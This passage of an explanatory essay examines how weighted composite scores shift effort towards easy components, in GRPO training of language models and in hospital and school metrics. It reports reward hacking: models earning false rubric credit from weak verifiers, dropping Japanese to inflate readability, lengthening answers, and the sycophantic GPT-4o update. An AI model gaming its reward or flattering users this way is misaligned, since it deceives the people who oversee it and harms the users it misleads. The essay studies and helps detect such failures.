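An output with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. When R is a sum of reward terms, GRPO adds the terms and then divides by the standard deviation of the total, so a term that raises this standard deviation shrinks the contribution of the others. This didn't happen in the simple calculation. At the start of the code example, the standard deviation would be 0.10 with the tests alone, but it is 0.51 with the layout term included. In a very large group, adding the layout term therefore cuts the tests' contribution to the update to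 about a fifth.

Suppose that in a group of four outputs, two have good layout but fail the tests, one has bad layout but passes them, and one fails both checks. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The only working program gets an advantage of 0.58, the same as the two outputs that have good layout but fail the tests. Now suppose all four outputs have good layout and one of them passes the tests. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the working program gets an advantage of 1.73 while the others get −0.58. Once the easy term stops varying, GRPO strongly rewards the rare success.

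Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a general formula for this. They prove that, as the group becomes infinitely large, the correlation between reward term i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ),

where σᵢ is the term's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. The proof is short. Subtracting a constant from the total and dividing by another doesn't change its correlation with anything, so the advantage and the total have the same correlation with term i. The covariance between term i and the total is the term's own variance plus Xᵢ. Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the formula.

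If the terms are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. For two independent terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. The correlations at the start of the code example are nearly the same as these, with the tests near 0.20 and layout at 0.98. A weight multiplies a term's standard deviation, so the designer would need to give the first term five times the weight of the second to make their correlations equal.

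A correlation of 0.20 is low but still positive, so training doesn't lower either term on average when the terms are independent, though it can when they conflict. If the two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a correlation of −0.3, the first has a correlation of about −0.10 with the advantage. Outputs that do better on the first term then tend to become less likely, even though its weight is positive. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation between the terms is below −0.2.

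### Translations that were no longer in Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese. They trained three language models, each with about three billion parameters, on texts from an annual translation competition and tested them on texts from a later year. The reward was the unweighted sum of two automatic measures. BLEURT estimates how accurate a translation is, and jReadability estimates how easy the Japanese is to read. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each model's translations from before and after training, but its verdicts weren't part of the reward.

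| Model | Readability, before and after GRPO | Accuracy, before and after GRPO | Judge's preference for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.70, 0.86 | 0.66, 0.62 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.65 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.67, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.60 | 35.6% |

Readability rose and accuracy fell in all three models. In the training run that Ichihara and colleagues plot for Sarashina, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores throughout, as we would expect from the theorem. They also found that the two scores were negatively correlated, though they measured this while training with their own method. A negative correlation would help explain why accuracy fell instead of rising slowly.

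The judge preferred the untrained model only in Llama's case. For Sarashina, the much easier Japanese seems to have outweighed some loss of accuracy. The judge is a language model, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation.

Llama's readability score rose so far partly because the training favoured translations without difficult Japanese words, and some outputs eventually contained no Japanese at all. In one example, the trained model turned an English sentence about technology into a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A model that Ichihara and colleagues had trained by their own method translated the same text into Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

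The English sentence has a total of 1.56 and the Japanese one 1.09. Unequal variation may have directed training towards readability, but even a perfect optimiser that ignored variance would have chosen the English sentence, which is the wrong answer. The accuracy measure took off only 0.12 for failing to translate at all, while the readability measure added 0.59.

The averages support this. GRPO raised the sum of the two measures by 0.12 for Sarashina, 0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Llama. Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, divides each term by its standard deviation before adding them. It raised the sum by only 0.09, 0.01 and 0.03, yet the judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model in 77, 89 and 69 per cent of comparisons. GRPO was better at maximising the reward as written, but that reward didn't express what the designers wanted.

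The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, with a different readability measure. A language detector classified 14.7 per cent of Llama's outputs as not Chinese before training and 68.7 per cent after GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the share was 70.7 per cent. This fits the theorem, since dividing the total by a constant doesn't change the balance between its terms.

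Larger groups didn't help either. When Ichihara and colleagues increased the group from two outputs to six, Sarashina's readability after GRPO rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. More samples presumably gave a better estimate of which outputs had the highest total reward, and those were the readable ones.

The trade-off does not occur in every model. In a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy at 0.68. In an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, readability rose from 0.89 to 0.92, while accuracy fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.57. These are single comparisons on one task, so they can't show whether larger models are generally less prone to the trade-off.

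### Why high variance isn't the same as low difficulty

Ichihara and colleagues show that GRPO favours terms with high variance. They don't claim that these terms are easy, and variance alone doesn't show how hard a term is. A check that 99 per cent of outputs pass is easy, but it has the same low variance as a hard one that only 1 per cent pass. A pass-or-fail term varies most when half the outputs pass, which may mean that the task is moderately difficult, or that it is very hard and the model has already half learned it.

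Variance can also come from noise. A term that adds a random number to each score has a high standard deviation and a high correlation with the advantage, but no lasting correlation with s. On average it doesn't move the model in any direction, but it makes the other terms harder to detect.

Another experiment by Ichihara and colleagues is an example of this. A small program repeatedly chose among 50 options, each with a fixed average value, and received three rewards for each choice. The first reward was the option's value plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The second and third had much less noise, though the second also subtracted a tenth of the first. GRPO raised the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. On average, however, all three rewards rank the options in the same order, so a program that had learned to do well on the noisy reward would also have done well on the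 others. The noise slowed learning without any easy term drawing effort away from a hard one.

To predict which term will improve first, a designer therefore needs to know how much each term varies and whether it varies with something that an update can change. For readability, the model could choose simpler words, or English ones. The closest equivalent to a hospital's return per hour is the gain in the weighted score from one more update. A short trial run with each term on its own would give a rough estimate of this gain.

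### Robots that stand still

Researchers ran into a similar problem with simulated robots well before GRPO. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated robots to walk, using standard tasks whose rewards included a survival bonus. In the Humanoid task, the robot got a bonus of 5 points for every time step until it fell, so a robot that stood still for the full 1,000 steps earned almost 5,000 points.

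Mania and colleagues' training method found policies that did this, and they think these policies were probably local optima, meaning that any small change made the score worse. A robot learning to walk falls a lot at first, and one that falls at step 100 loses 4,500 points of survival bonus. The bonus doesn't affect training while every attempt stays upright, but it penalises the attempts that might lead to walking. Their method compares the total scores of slightly altered policies and doesn't use s(y), so the problem isn't confined to one training formula.

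The bonus also made progress hard to judge. Other researchers had counted the Humanoid task as learned once a policy scored 2,500, which a robot easily passes by standing still. Another published threshold was 5,280, slightly above the score for standing still. Mania and colleagues used 6,000 and left the bonus out of the reward during training.

A survival bonus can still be useful. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per timestep for a two-legged robot and tested every trained policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the robot fell forward and rarely discovered how to walk, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. The robot had to learn to stay upright before it could learn to walk, and the bonus helped as long as it wasn't too large.

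The same experiments show that the effort a term takes depends on what the model controls. Two versions used the same reward. In one, the model set the force at each joint, and in the other, it set a target angle for each joint and a built-in controller supplied the force. Training got stuck on standing still more often in the second version, where standing still is easier because the model only has to hold one set of angles.

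The problem has recurred. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports robots standing on the spot in a later version of the Humanoid task, with another training method. A robot parkour project, *Echo in the Steps* (2026), gives 3 points for each step that the robot stays "alive". A separate penalty, named "Don't Wait", subtracts 1.5 points per step if the robot stands still after a command to move forward, and up to 4.5 if it backs away. The standing robot keeps half of its survival bonus but misses most of the 2 points available for matching the commanded speed.

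### Longer answers

In the robot tasks, the designers had written down the easy term, but a model trained on human preferences can find one that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. This single number can depend on several features of an answer, including length.

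In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from longer answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets using PPO, the most common method before GRPO. They then sorted answers from before and after training by length, into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one), and compared rewards within each band. Because answers in the same band are nearly equal in length, length can explain little of any improvement within it.

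| Preference data | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59, 94 | 27% |

The 2 per cent is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. When Singhal and colleagues held the model closer to its starting point, more answers overlapped and the share rose to 15 per cent. They suggest that Stack's share is higher because its answers were already close to the length limit, so most of the remaining gain had to come from something other than length.

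They then discarded the reward model and rewarded only length, up to a target. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56 per cent of WebGPT comparisons and 64 per cent of conversation comparisons, against 58 and 63 per cent for the model trained with the full reward model. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have liked long answers too. But the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48 per cent of WebGPT comparisons and 52 per cent of conversation comparisons, although these answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training for length must have changed something else, perhaps the amount of detail.

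Singhal and colleagues traced most of the problem to the reward models. For WebGPT, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.72. Changes to the PPO stage shortened the answers, but they were still longer than before training. Nobody had given length a weight, so a designer could not have found the problem by reading a list of components.

Later work finds that the bias persists, but not always in the same direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to school maths problems. An older model did so 84 per cent of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50 per cent when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was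 concise. One of them picked it 81 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when it was wordy. With those newer models, at least in mathematics, the easy way to gain reward might be to write less.

Answers can also grow longer when no reward favours length. The original form of GRPO averages each answer's contribution over its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalised less. If the answer's advantage is −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that this makes outputs longer, especially incorrect ones. An engineer who sees answers getting longer during GRPO training can't assume that the reward is the cause.

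### The user-feedback reward in GPT-4o

Adding a reward term can also weaken the influence of existing terms. OpenAI gave this as part of its explanation for a failed update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The update, released in April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

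According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The GRPO formula shows how this could happen without anyone lowering the main term's weight. When a reward has only one term, that term has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding an independent term with the same standard deviation lowers the correlation to 0.71, or to 0.45 if the added term's standard deviation is twice as large. OpenAI doesn't name its training method or give the weights, so this is only one possible explanation.

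OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the new reward caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison between versions trained with and without the feedback reward. It also didn't report whether thumbs-up ratings had risen while the main reward fell, or whether agreeable answers were easier for the model to learn than good ones. The sycophancy could have come from a shift towards an easier term, but a new term with too much weight would have produced the same result.

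OpenAI's checks before release were poorly suited to catching the problem. It tested the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good, but the measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' ratings.

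## Detecting a shift of effort from the component scores

Outside model training, reviewers of a composite score usually have no record of how people spent their time, but they can learn a good deal from each component's scores before and after the composite took effect.

### Splitting the rise by component

The simplest check is to multiply each component's change by its weight. The results add up to the rise in the composite. In the worked example, where an agent spent 100 hours on three components, the composite rose by 20 points:

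| Component | Weight | Change in score | Contribution to the composite | Share of the rise | Share if hours had followed the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| B | 30% | +40 | 12 | 60% | 24% |
| C | 20% | +40 | 8 | 40% | 43% |

A share of the rise larger than C's weight does not by itself show that C got too much attention. The shares match the weights only if every component rises by the same number of points, which is unlikely when some points take eight times as long to gain as others. The last column describes an agent who divided their time in proportion to the weights, spending 50 hours on A, 30 on B and 20 on C. C would still have supplied 43 per cent of the rise.

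Component A's score needs explaining because it didn't change, even though A carries half the weight and had 60 points left to gain. If it had fallen, the other components' shares of the total gain would have added up to more than 100 per cent. In Ofsted's comparison of Progress 8 elements, the open slots similarly contributed more than the whole of a positive score.

The reviewer should use the same scale and weights for both dates. If the scheme recalculates its min-max scale every year, a hospital's score can change just because the slowest hospital in the country got faster. If the weights changed, the reviewer can multiply each component's change by its old weight and report the rest of the rise separately as the effect of reweighting. The reviewer should also do this calculation for each school or hospital before averaging, because opposite shifts can cancel out.

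### Nominal weight and actual influence

The reviewer can then check whether each component's weight matches its effect on the results. A component with a large weight does little to separate universities if they all score about the same on it.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose a measure of this influence, which they call the main effect. For component i it is

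Mᵢ = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) / Var(S),

where S is the composite. To calculate it, take the universities with roughly the same value of xᵢ and average their composites. Repeat this across the range of xᵢ, find the variance of those averages, and divide it by the variance of all the composites. In practice, a smooth curve fitted through the data supplies the averages. A main effect of 0 means that the average composite is the same at every value of the component, and 1 means that the component fully determines the composite. If the relationship is a straight line, the main effect is the squared correlation between the two.

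In one of their examples, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. The three are uncorrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications therefore account for 78 per cent of the variance in the composite, and the other two for 11 per cent each. (The article gives 1.6 per cent for each of the others, but the main effects of uncorrelated components in a weighted sum must add up to 100 per cent.) Rescaling all three to equal variance removes this imbalance, but correlations can create another. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, each has a main effect of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications.

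Paruolo and colleagues tested six published indices, including the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement:

| Component | Weight | Main effect | Share of all main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Opinion of employers | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Ratio of teachers to students | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Citations per member of staff | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
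| Overseas staff | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Overseas students | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The main effects add up to more than 1 because the components overlap, so the last column rescales them. The ratio of teachers to students, the ranking's main measure of teaching, had a fifth of the weight but only 9 per cent of the influence. Employers' opinions had a tenth of the weight but 24 per cent of the influence, presumably because employers and academics tend to favour the same universities.

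These figures exaggerate the mismatch a little. A main effect depends on the square of the weight, so even if the six components were unrelated and varied equally, the teaching ratio would have 16 per cent of the influence, not 20. The estimate also depends on how closely the curve follows the data, and the ratio's main effect ranges from 0.18 to 0.42 across the settings tested.

Changing the weights often can't correct such a mismatch. For five of the indices, Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each component its stated importance. In four of the five, at least one weight would have had to be negative.

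A component can account for all the differences between composite scores without receiving any effort. Suppose many agents start with different scores on A, B and C, and each has just enough time to raise B and C to 100. Any difference between their final composites then comes from A, so A's main effect is 1 even though no agent spent time on it.

For the same reason, the main effect is a limited guide to which component a university or country should work on, though Paruolo and colleagues suggest it could help with that choice. One more point on a component adds its weight to the composite, whatever its main effect. Employers' opinions had a high main effect partly because universities that employers rated highly tended to have other strengths, and a university that improved only its standing with employers would not acquire those strengths. The main effect also doesn't account for how much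 work a point takes.

A term's influence on score differences matters more directly in GRPO, because training compares outputs to the same prompt. When the relationship between a term and the advantage is linear, the term's main effect within a group is the square of its correlation with the advantage. Noise can still inflate this main effect.

### Comparing each gain with a measure that carries no points

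Neither calculation shows whether a gain is real. To find out, the reviewer needs another measure of the same quality, one that doesn't affect the agent's reward. Household surveys in El Salvador provided such a measure for check-ups after birth, and a separate judge provided one for overall quality in the MO-GRPO translation experiments. For a school qualification, a sample of pupils could take a short test whose results are not published by school.

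Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, so the reward was a composite with many components. Another model, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training iterations, three stronger models from different companies marked the answers against the same rubrics, without affecting the reward.

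Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the verifier since the previous check that all three judges rejected. With a weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The model could therefore get false credit much more easily from the weak verifier, where such credit made up a growing part of its gains.

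They then had the judges compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

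A second marker using the same criteria can find wrongly awarded points, but a reviewer also needs a judgement made without the criteria to find out whether the correctly awarded points are worth having. That judgement also covers qualities that have no weight in the score, so a poor result may come from neglect of unmeasured work rather than a shift between components. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their judges are models and may miss the same things as the verifier, and that they trained only once in each setting.

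When the recorded measure and the survey both rise but the survey rises less, as in El Salvador, the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Part of the recorded gain may be false, or the survey may respond less to real improvement. The reviewer can check how closely the two moved together before anything depended on the score. Even a fully confirmed gain on C doesn't show whether people did less work on A to achieve it.

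### Timing and differences in cost

Timing gives stronger evidence of a shift. If C had been rising at the same rate for years before anyone announced its weight, the weight probably didn't cause the rise. If effort moved from A to C, C should speed up and A should slow down at about the same time.

Suppose C had been gaining 2 points a year and A had been gaining 3. In the year after the announcement, C gains 12 and A gains none, which puts C 10 points above its trend and A 3 below. A simple before-and-after comparison would show only that A was flat.

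The announcement date separates the old trend from the response better than the date of the first payment, because agents may respond early, as some general practices seem to have done before QOF payments began. A reviewer who counts an early response as part of the old trend will underestimate the effect of the weight.

A new guideline, a change in funding or another event in the same year may explain the whole pattern. Comparing agents that find different components easier to improve helps to separate the causes. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the one that found A slow to improve worked on B, and the other worked on A. A guideline that made B more important would tend to raise B at both. If B rises mainly at the first hospital and A mainly at the second, the equal-returns rule is the better explanation.

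The reviewer should collect estimates of how hard each component is to improve before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to assume that whatever rose was easy to improve. How hard the components are relative to each other is more useful to know than how hard they are overall. A well-run hospital may find every component easier to improve, and would probably have done better than others under any score, but that doesn't explain why it improved on A and not on B.

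Another test is to remove C's weight, as the QOF did with many indicators in 2014. If effort had shifted from A to C, A should then recover. Few governments would change a score just to run this test, but engineers can do so more easily by training the same starting model with and without the suspected reward term. They need several runs of each kind, because even runs with identical rewards can differ.

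### Innocent explanations and how to test them

An agent may be doing the easy work first and intend to do the rest later. If the agent in the worked example had another 100 hours, it would spend them all on A, raising it from 40 to 65, because it would have nothing left to gain on B or C. A reviewer would then see that A supplied all of the rise in the score over the second 100 hours, after supplying none of it over the first.

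The test is whether A starts to rise once C levels off. A reviewer who can't wait for that can look for evidence of preparation. For example, a hospital that really plans to rebuild a ward to reduce infections should already have a budget and a date for the work.

In model training, the formula gives some reason to wait for the easy term to level off. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that once an extra reward term has become constant, the GRPO advantage is the same as with the correctness reward alone. If correctness still doesn't improve after that, the easy term is no longer holding it back. The model may have become worse at the hard task in the meantime, or the task may have been too hard for it from the start.

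A component near its maximum can't rise much, however hard people work on it. To account for this, the reviewer can divide each component's gain by the most it could have gained. B and C each gained 40 of a possible 40 points, and A gained none of a possible 60, so a ceiling doesn't explain A's result.

The highest score anyone can reach may be well below the official maximum. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a training run with a length reward that peaks at 1 for an answer of 512 words. The run cut answers off at 128 tokens, so the reward could range only from 0.61 to about 0.76. A score of 0.75 would therefore be almost as high as possible, even though it would appear to have room to rise on a chart from 0 to 1. For hospitals or schools, the best results among similar institutions roughly indicate the practical maximum.

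Some cheap gains, like those from the extra triage nurse, are worth having. If a measure that carries no points confirms that the gain is real, and the other components stay on their earlier trends, nobody has lost anything. If another component has slowed, the designer has to decide whether the trade was worth making.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes an experiment that added a rubric to the reward for a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Training was bound to raise the rubric's own score, so the researchers disregarded it and used two judges that never saw the rubric. The model trained with the rubric scored higher than the one trained without it, both with these judges and on a separate measure of answer quality. The gains were small, for example from 0.637 to 0.648 with one judge,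 but they appeared at every rubric weight tested.

A component score may have risen because staff started to write down work they already did. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, and a missing reading counts as a failure, as it did in the QOF. In the first year the practice has readings for 60 patients, 45 of them under control, so it scores 45 per cent. The next year it has readings for 90, with 66 under control, and its score rises to 66 per cent. But among patients with readings, the share under control falls from 75 to 73 per cent.

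The 30 newly measured patients may be unlike the others, so the best comparison uses the 60 who had readings in both years. Where the records don't allow this, an outcome that staff don't record themselves, such as hospital admissions, can be a check. Better recording can be useful, since a doctor who has the reading can act on it. Recording also takes time, so a practice may have shifted effort to C even when most of C's gain comes from recording alone.

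### Curves to log when training a model

With a trained model, the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct what happened from two sets of results, because the training software can record every reward term at every step. Several curves are useful for each term:

| Curve | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average score on training outputs | It falls while the total reward rises |
| Standard deviation within groups | It shrinks towards zero |
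| Share of groups in which all outputs score the same | It stays high |
| Score from an independent measure, on prompts kept out of training | It levels off or falls while the training score rises |

The total reward can't replace the component curves, because a rise in one term can more than offset a fall in another. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, an extreme case, criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and the share that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent during training. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent, and the share met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. On a rough calculation that treats these shares as component scores, the first group added 13.4 points to the reward and the second subtracted 0.2. If the second group had fallen to zero, the total would still have risen by about 9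 points.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. When reward and test results diverge like this, Verma advises looking at the reward's components first.

Standard software already records some of these curves. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a separate curve for each reward function in its GRPO trainer. Swift, another training library, records the average and standard deviation of each function and of the weighted total. But it calculates each function's standard deviation across all outputs, whereas GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all outputs pass a test on half the prompts and all fail it on the other half, the standard deviation across all outputs is 0.5, yet the test has no effect on any update. Each function's standard deviation within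 groups is therefore more useful to track.

A group with no spread in its scores can mean either that the model has learned the term or that it almost never earns it, and the average score shows which. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for models such as image generators, treats a share of such groups that stays above one half as a sign that the reward is saturated or the difficulty is badly set.

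Some researchers also log how strongly each term influences the model's training. *ORPG* (2026), which trains a model to be both useful and harmless, records the typical size of the advantage for each objective. Late in training, the usefulness advantage was 0.89 and the usefulness reward was 1.52 with the full method, compared with 0.52 and 1.15 without its two coordinating steps. A large advantage doesn't by itself show progress, so the paper interprets it together with the growth of the reward.

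*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gets its independent measure by having a stronger judge re-mark answers to questions unlike those in training every 20 steps. It tracks the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. An engineer can break that share down by criterion to see which components are receiving false points.

Repeated judging by strong models is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They give the model being trained the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable those answers would be from the same model without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria during training. In all four main runs, this signal closely followed the reward from the panel of judges, with correlations of 0.91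 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak verifiers, the training reward was still at or near its highest point when training ended, well after the panel's reward had peaked. An engineer can use the signal to decide roughly when to stop, but still needs a separate curve for each component to find out which one went wrong.

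## Redesigning a score that people and organisations answer to

A designer who finds that a score has drawn effort away from an important component can change the weights, limit the points each component can contribute, or combine the components differently. The designer can also hide the weights, change who does the work, or change how much depends on the result.

The earlier worked example shows how far several of these remedies go. An agent divides 100 hours among components A, B and C, which have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, start at 40, 60 and 60, and take 4, 2 and 0.5 hours to raise by a point. Under a weighted sum, the agent spends 20 hours raising C to 100 and 80 hours raising B to 100, and leaves A at 40. If the weights equal the true value of a point on each component, this is the best use of the time and every remedy makes things worse. But suppose the designer finds a score of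 40 on A unacceptable.

### Changing the weights to offset the costs

The most direct remedy is to give more weight to the components that take longer to improve. With the equalising weights from earlier, about 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077, the agent has no reason to avoid A or to prefer it, so a designer who wants A to come first has to raise its weight a little further.

These weights reflect effort, so they no longer show how much the designer values each component. An agent who spent all 100 hours on A would raise it to 65. At the original weights, that gain is worth 12.5 points, less than the 20 points from the agent's old plan.

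The new weights also suit only one combination of hours needed per point. At the second hospital from the earlier example, a point on A takes two hours instead of four, so an hour on A now adds 0.308 to the score, twice as much as an hour on B or C. The hospital spends all its time on A, which rises to 90, and none on B or C, whereas under the old weights it at least raised C to its maximum.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, prove that publishing several sets of weights and letting each agent choose one can't solve this in a model with two tasks where only the agents know which task they find easier. Suppose some teachers find maths twice as tiring to teach as reading, and others find the reverse. To get the first group to teach both, the school has to pay twice as much for a point in maths as for a point in reading, and for the second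 group it has to do the opposite.

If the school offers both formulas on otherwise equal terms, teachers who find reading easy choose the one that pays double for reading, and then teach only reading. The school can add a fixed sum to the formula meant for them, which pays double for maths, but that formula appeals even more to teachers who find maths easy. Whatever the fixed sums, at least one group ends up teaching a single subject. The proof holds even if the difference in tiredness is tiny.

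Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, describe a related weakness, which is that the best incentive schemes in their model are generally "fragile". Ederer and colleagues explain this to mean that a small change in the agent's preferences can cause a large change in behaviour and a large loss to the principal. How hard each component is to improve also changes over time. A hospital that has rebuilt its ward may find infections much easier to reduce, and the designer then has to estimate that difficulty again. Each new set of weights also makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

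Reweighting is safer when one item gives nearly everyone too many points. English schools, for example, used an IT certificate called the ECDL to raise their Progress 8 scores. A distinction counted as 7 points, but the pupils who earned one averaged 4.6 in their GCSEs. Counting it as 4.6 would have removed the average gain without requiring data on how many hours each school spent on the course.

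### Caps, floors and diminishing credit

A cap stops a component from earning credit above a certain level. Suppose C counts only up to 80. The agent reaches that level in 10 hours, then spends 80 hours filling B, the next easiest component, which leaves 10 hours for A. The cap therefore lowers C by 20 points and raises A by only 2.5.

To send much effort to A, the designer has to cap B as well. If B and C each count only up to 80, the agent spends 10 hours on C, 40 on B and 50 on A, raising A to 52.5. The proposed cap of two technical awards in Progress 8 could have the same limitation as capping C alone, since a school that has reached the cap would have a reason to look for the easiest GCSEs to fill the remaining slots.

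A floor requires a minimum level on a component. If the composite counts only if A reaches 50, the agent spends 40 hours getting A there, 20 on C and the last 40 on B. A then stops at exactly 50, because the next point on it earns no more than it did without the floor. An agent who started with 20 on A would need 120 hours to reach 50, so with only 100 hours they gain nothing by working on any component. A floor can therefore discourage the weakest performers, who may be the ones the designer most wanted to help.

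A pass mark for the total score cannot replace a minimum for each component. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) analyse people who need to reach a pass mark, such as loan applicants. In their model, someone who has already passed makes no effort. Someone who falls short, knows the scoring rule and faces constant costs can do no better than to put all their effort into the one feature that adds most to the score per unit of cost. A pass mark therefore reduces how long people work on the easy component but gives them no reason to work on a hard one.

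Diminishing credit avoids these sudden changes by making each further point on a component worth slightly less than the one before. A component could, for instance, contribute ten times its square root, so that a level of 64 earns 80 and a level of 100 earns 100. In the example, C still fills first, but the other 80 hours divide into about 49 for A and 31 for B. The curve needs as much justification as the weights do, because it sets how much a point is worth at each level. It is also harder to explain to the people it affects.

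Caps and curves both limit how much the agent can gain from altered records, but the points it still gets from those records are just as false.

### Multiplying the components or counting only the lowest

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the components together, using the weights as powers:

G = A^0.5 × B^0.3 × C^0.2

Raising a component by 1 per cent raises G by a percentage roughly equal to the component's weight. One point is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one, so with equal weights, a point adds more to G on a weak component. Dividing each component's weight by its current score and by the hours a point takes gives a way to compare returns on effort.

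At the start this gives returns of 0.0031 for A, 0.0025 for B and 0.0067 for C. The agent still begins with C, which has the highest return until it reaches its maximum after 20 hours. A has a higher return than B, so the agent spends the next 40 hours raising A to 50. The two returns are then equal, and the agent spends 25 of the last 40 hours on A and 15 on B. In total, A gets 65 hours, B 15 and C 20.

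A stricter rule sets the composite equal to the lowest component. As with the safety checks earlier, A gets the first 80 hours, and all three components end at about 63.

| Rule | Hours for A, B, C | Final levels of A, B, C | Final levels added at the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0, 80, 20 | 40, 100, 100 | 70.0 |
| Cap of 80 on C | 10, 80, 10 | 42.5, 100, 80 | 67.3 |
| Cap of 80 on B and C | 50, 40, 10 | 52.5, 80, 80 | 66.3 |
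| Floor of 50 on A | 40, 40, 20 | 50, 80, 100 | 69.0 |
| Square-root credit | 49, 31, 20 | 52, 75, 100 | 68.8 |
| Geometric mean | 65, 15, 20 | 56.25, 67.5, 100 | 68.4 |
| Minimum | 92, 6, 2 | 63, 63, 63 | 63.1 |

The last column shows the loss from each remedy if the original weights were right. The geometric mean raises A by more than 16 points and loses only 1.6. The minimum raises A slightly more but loses almost 7, mainly because the agent no longer collects C's points, which take very little time to earn.

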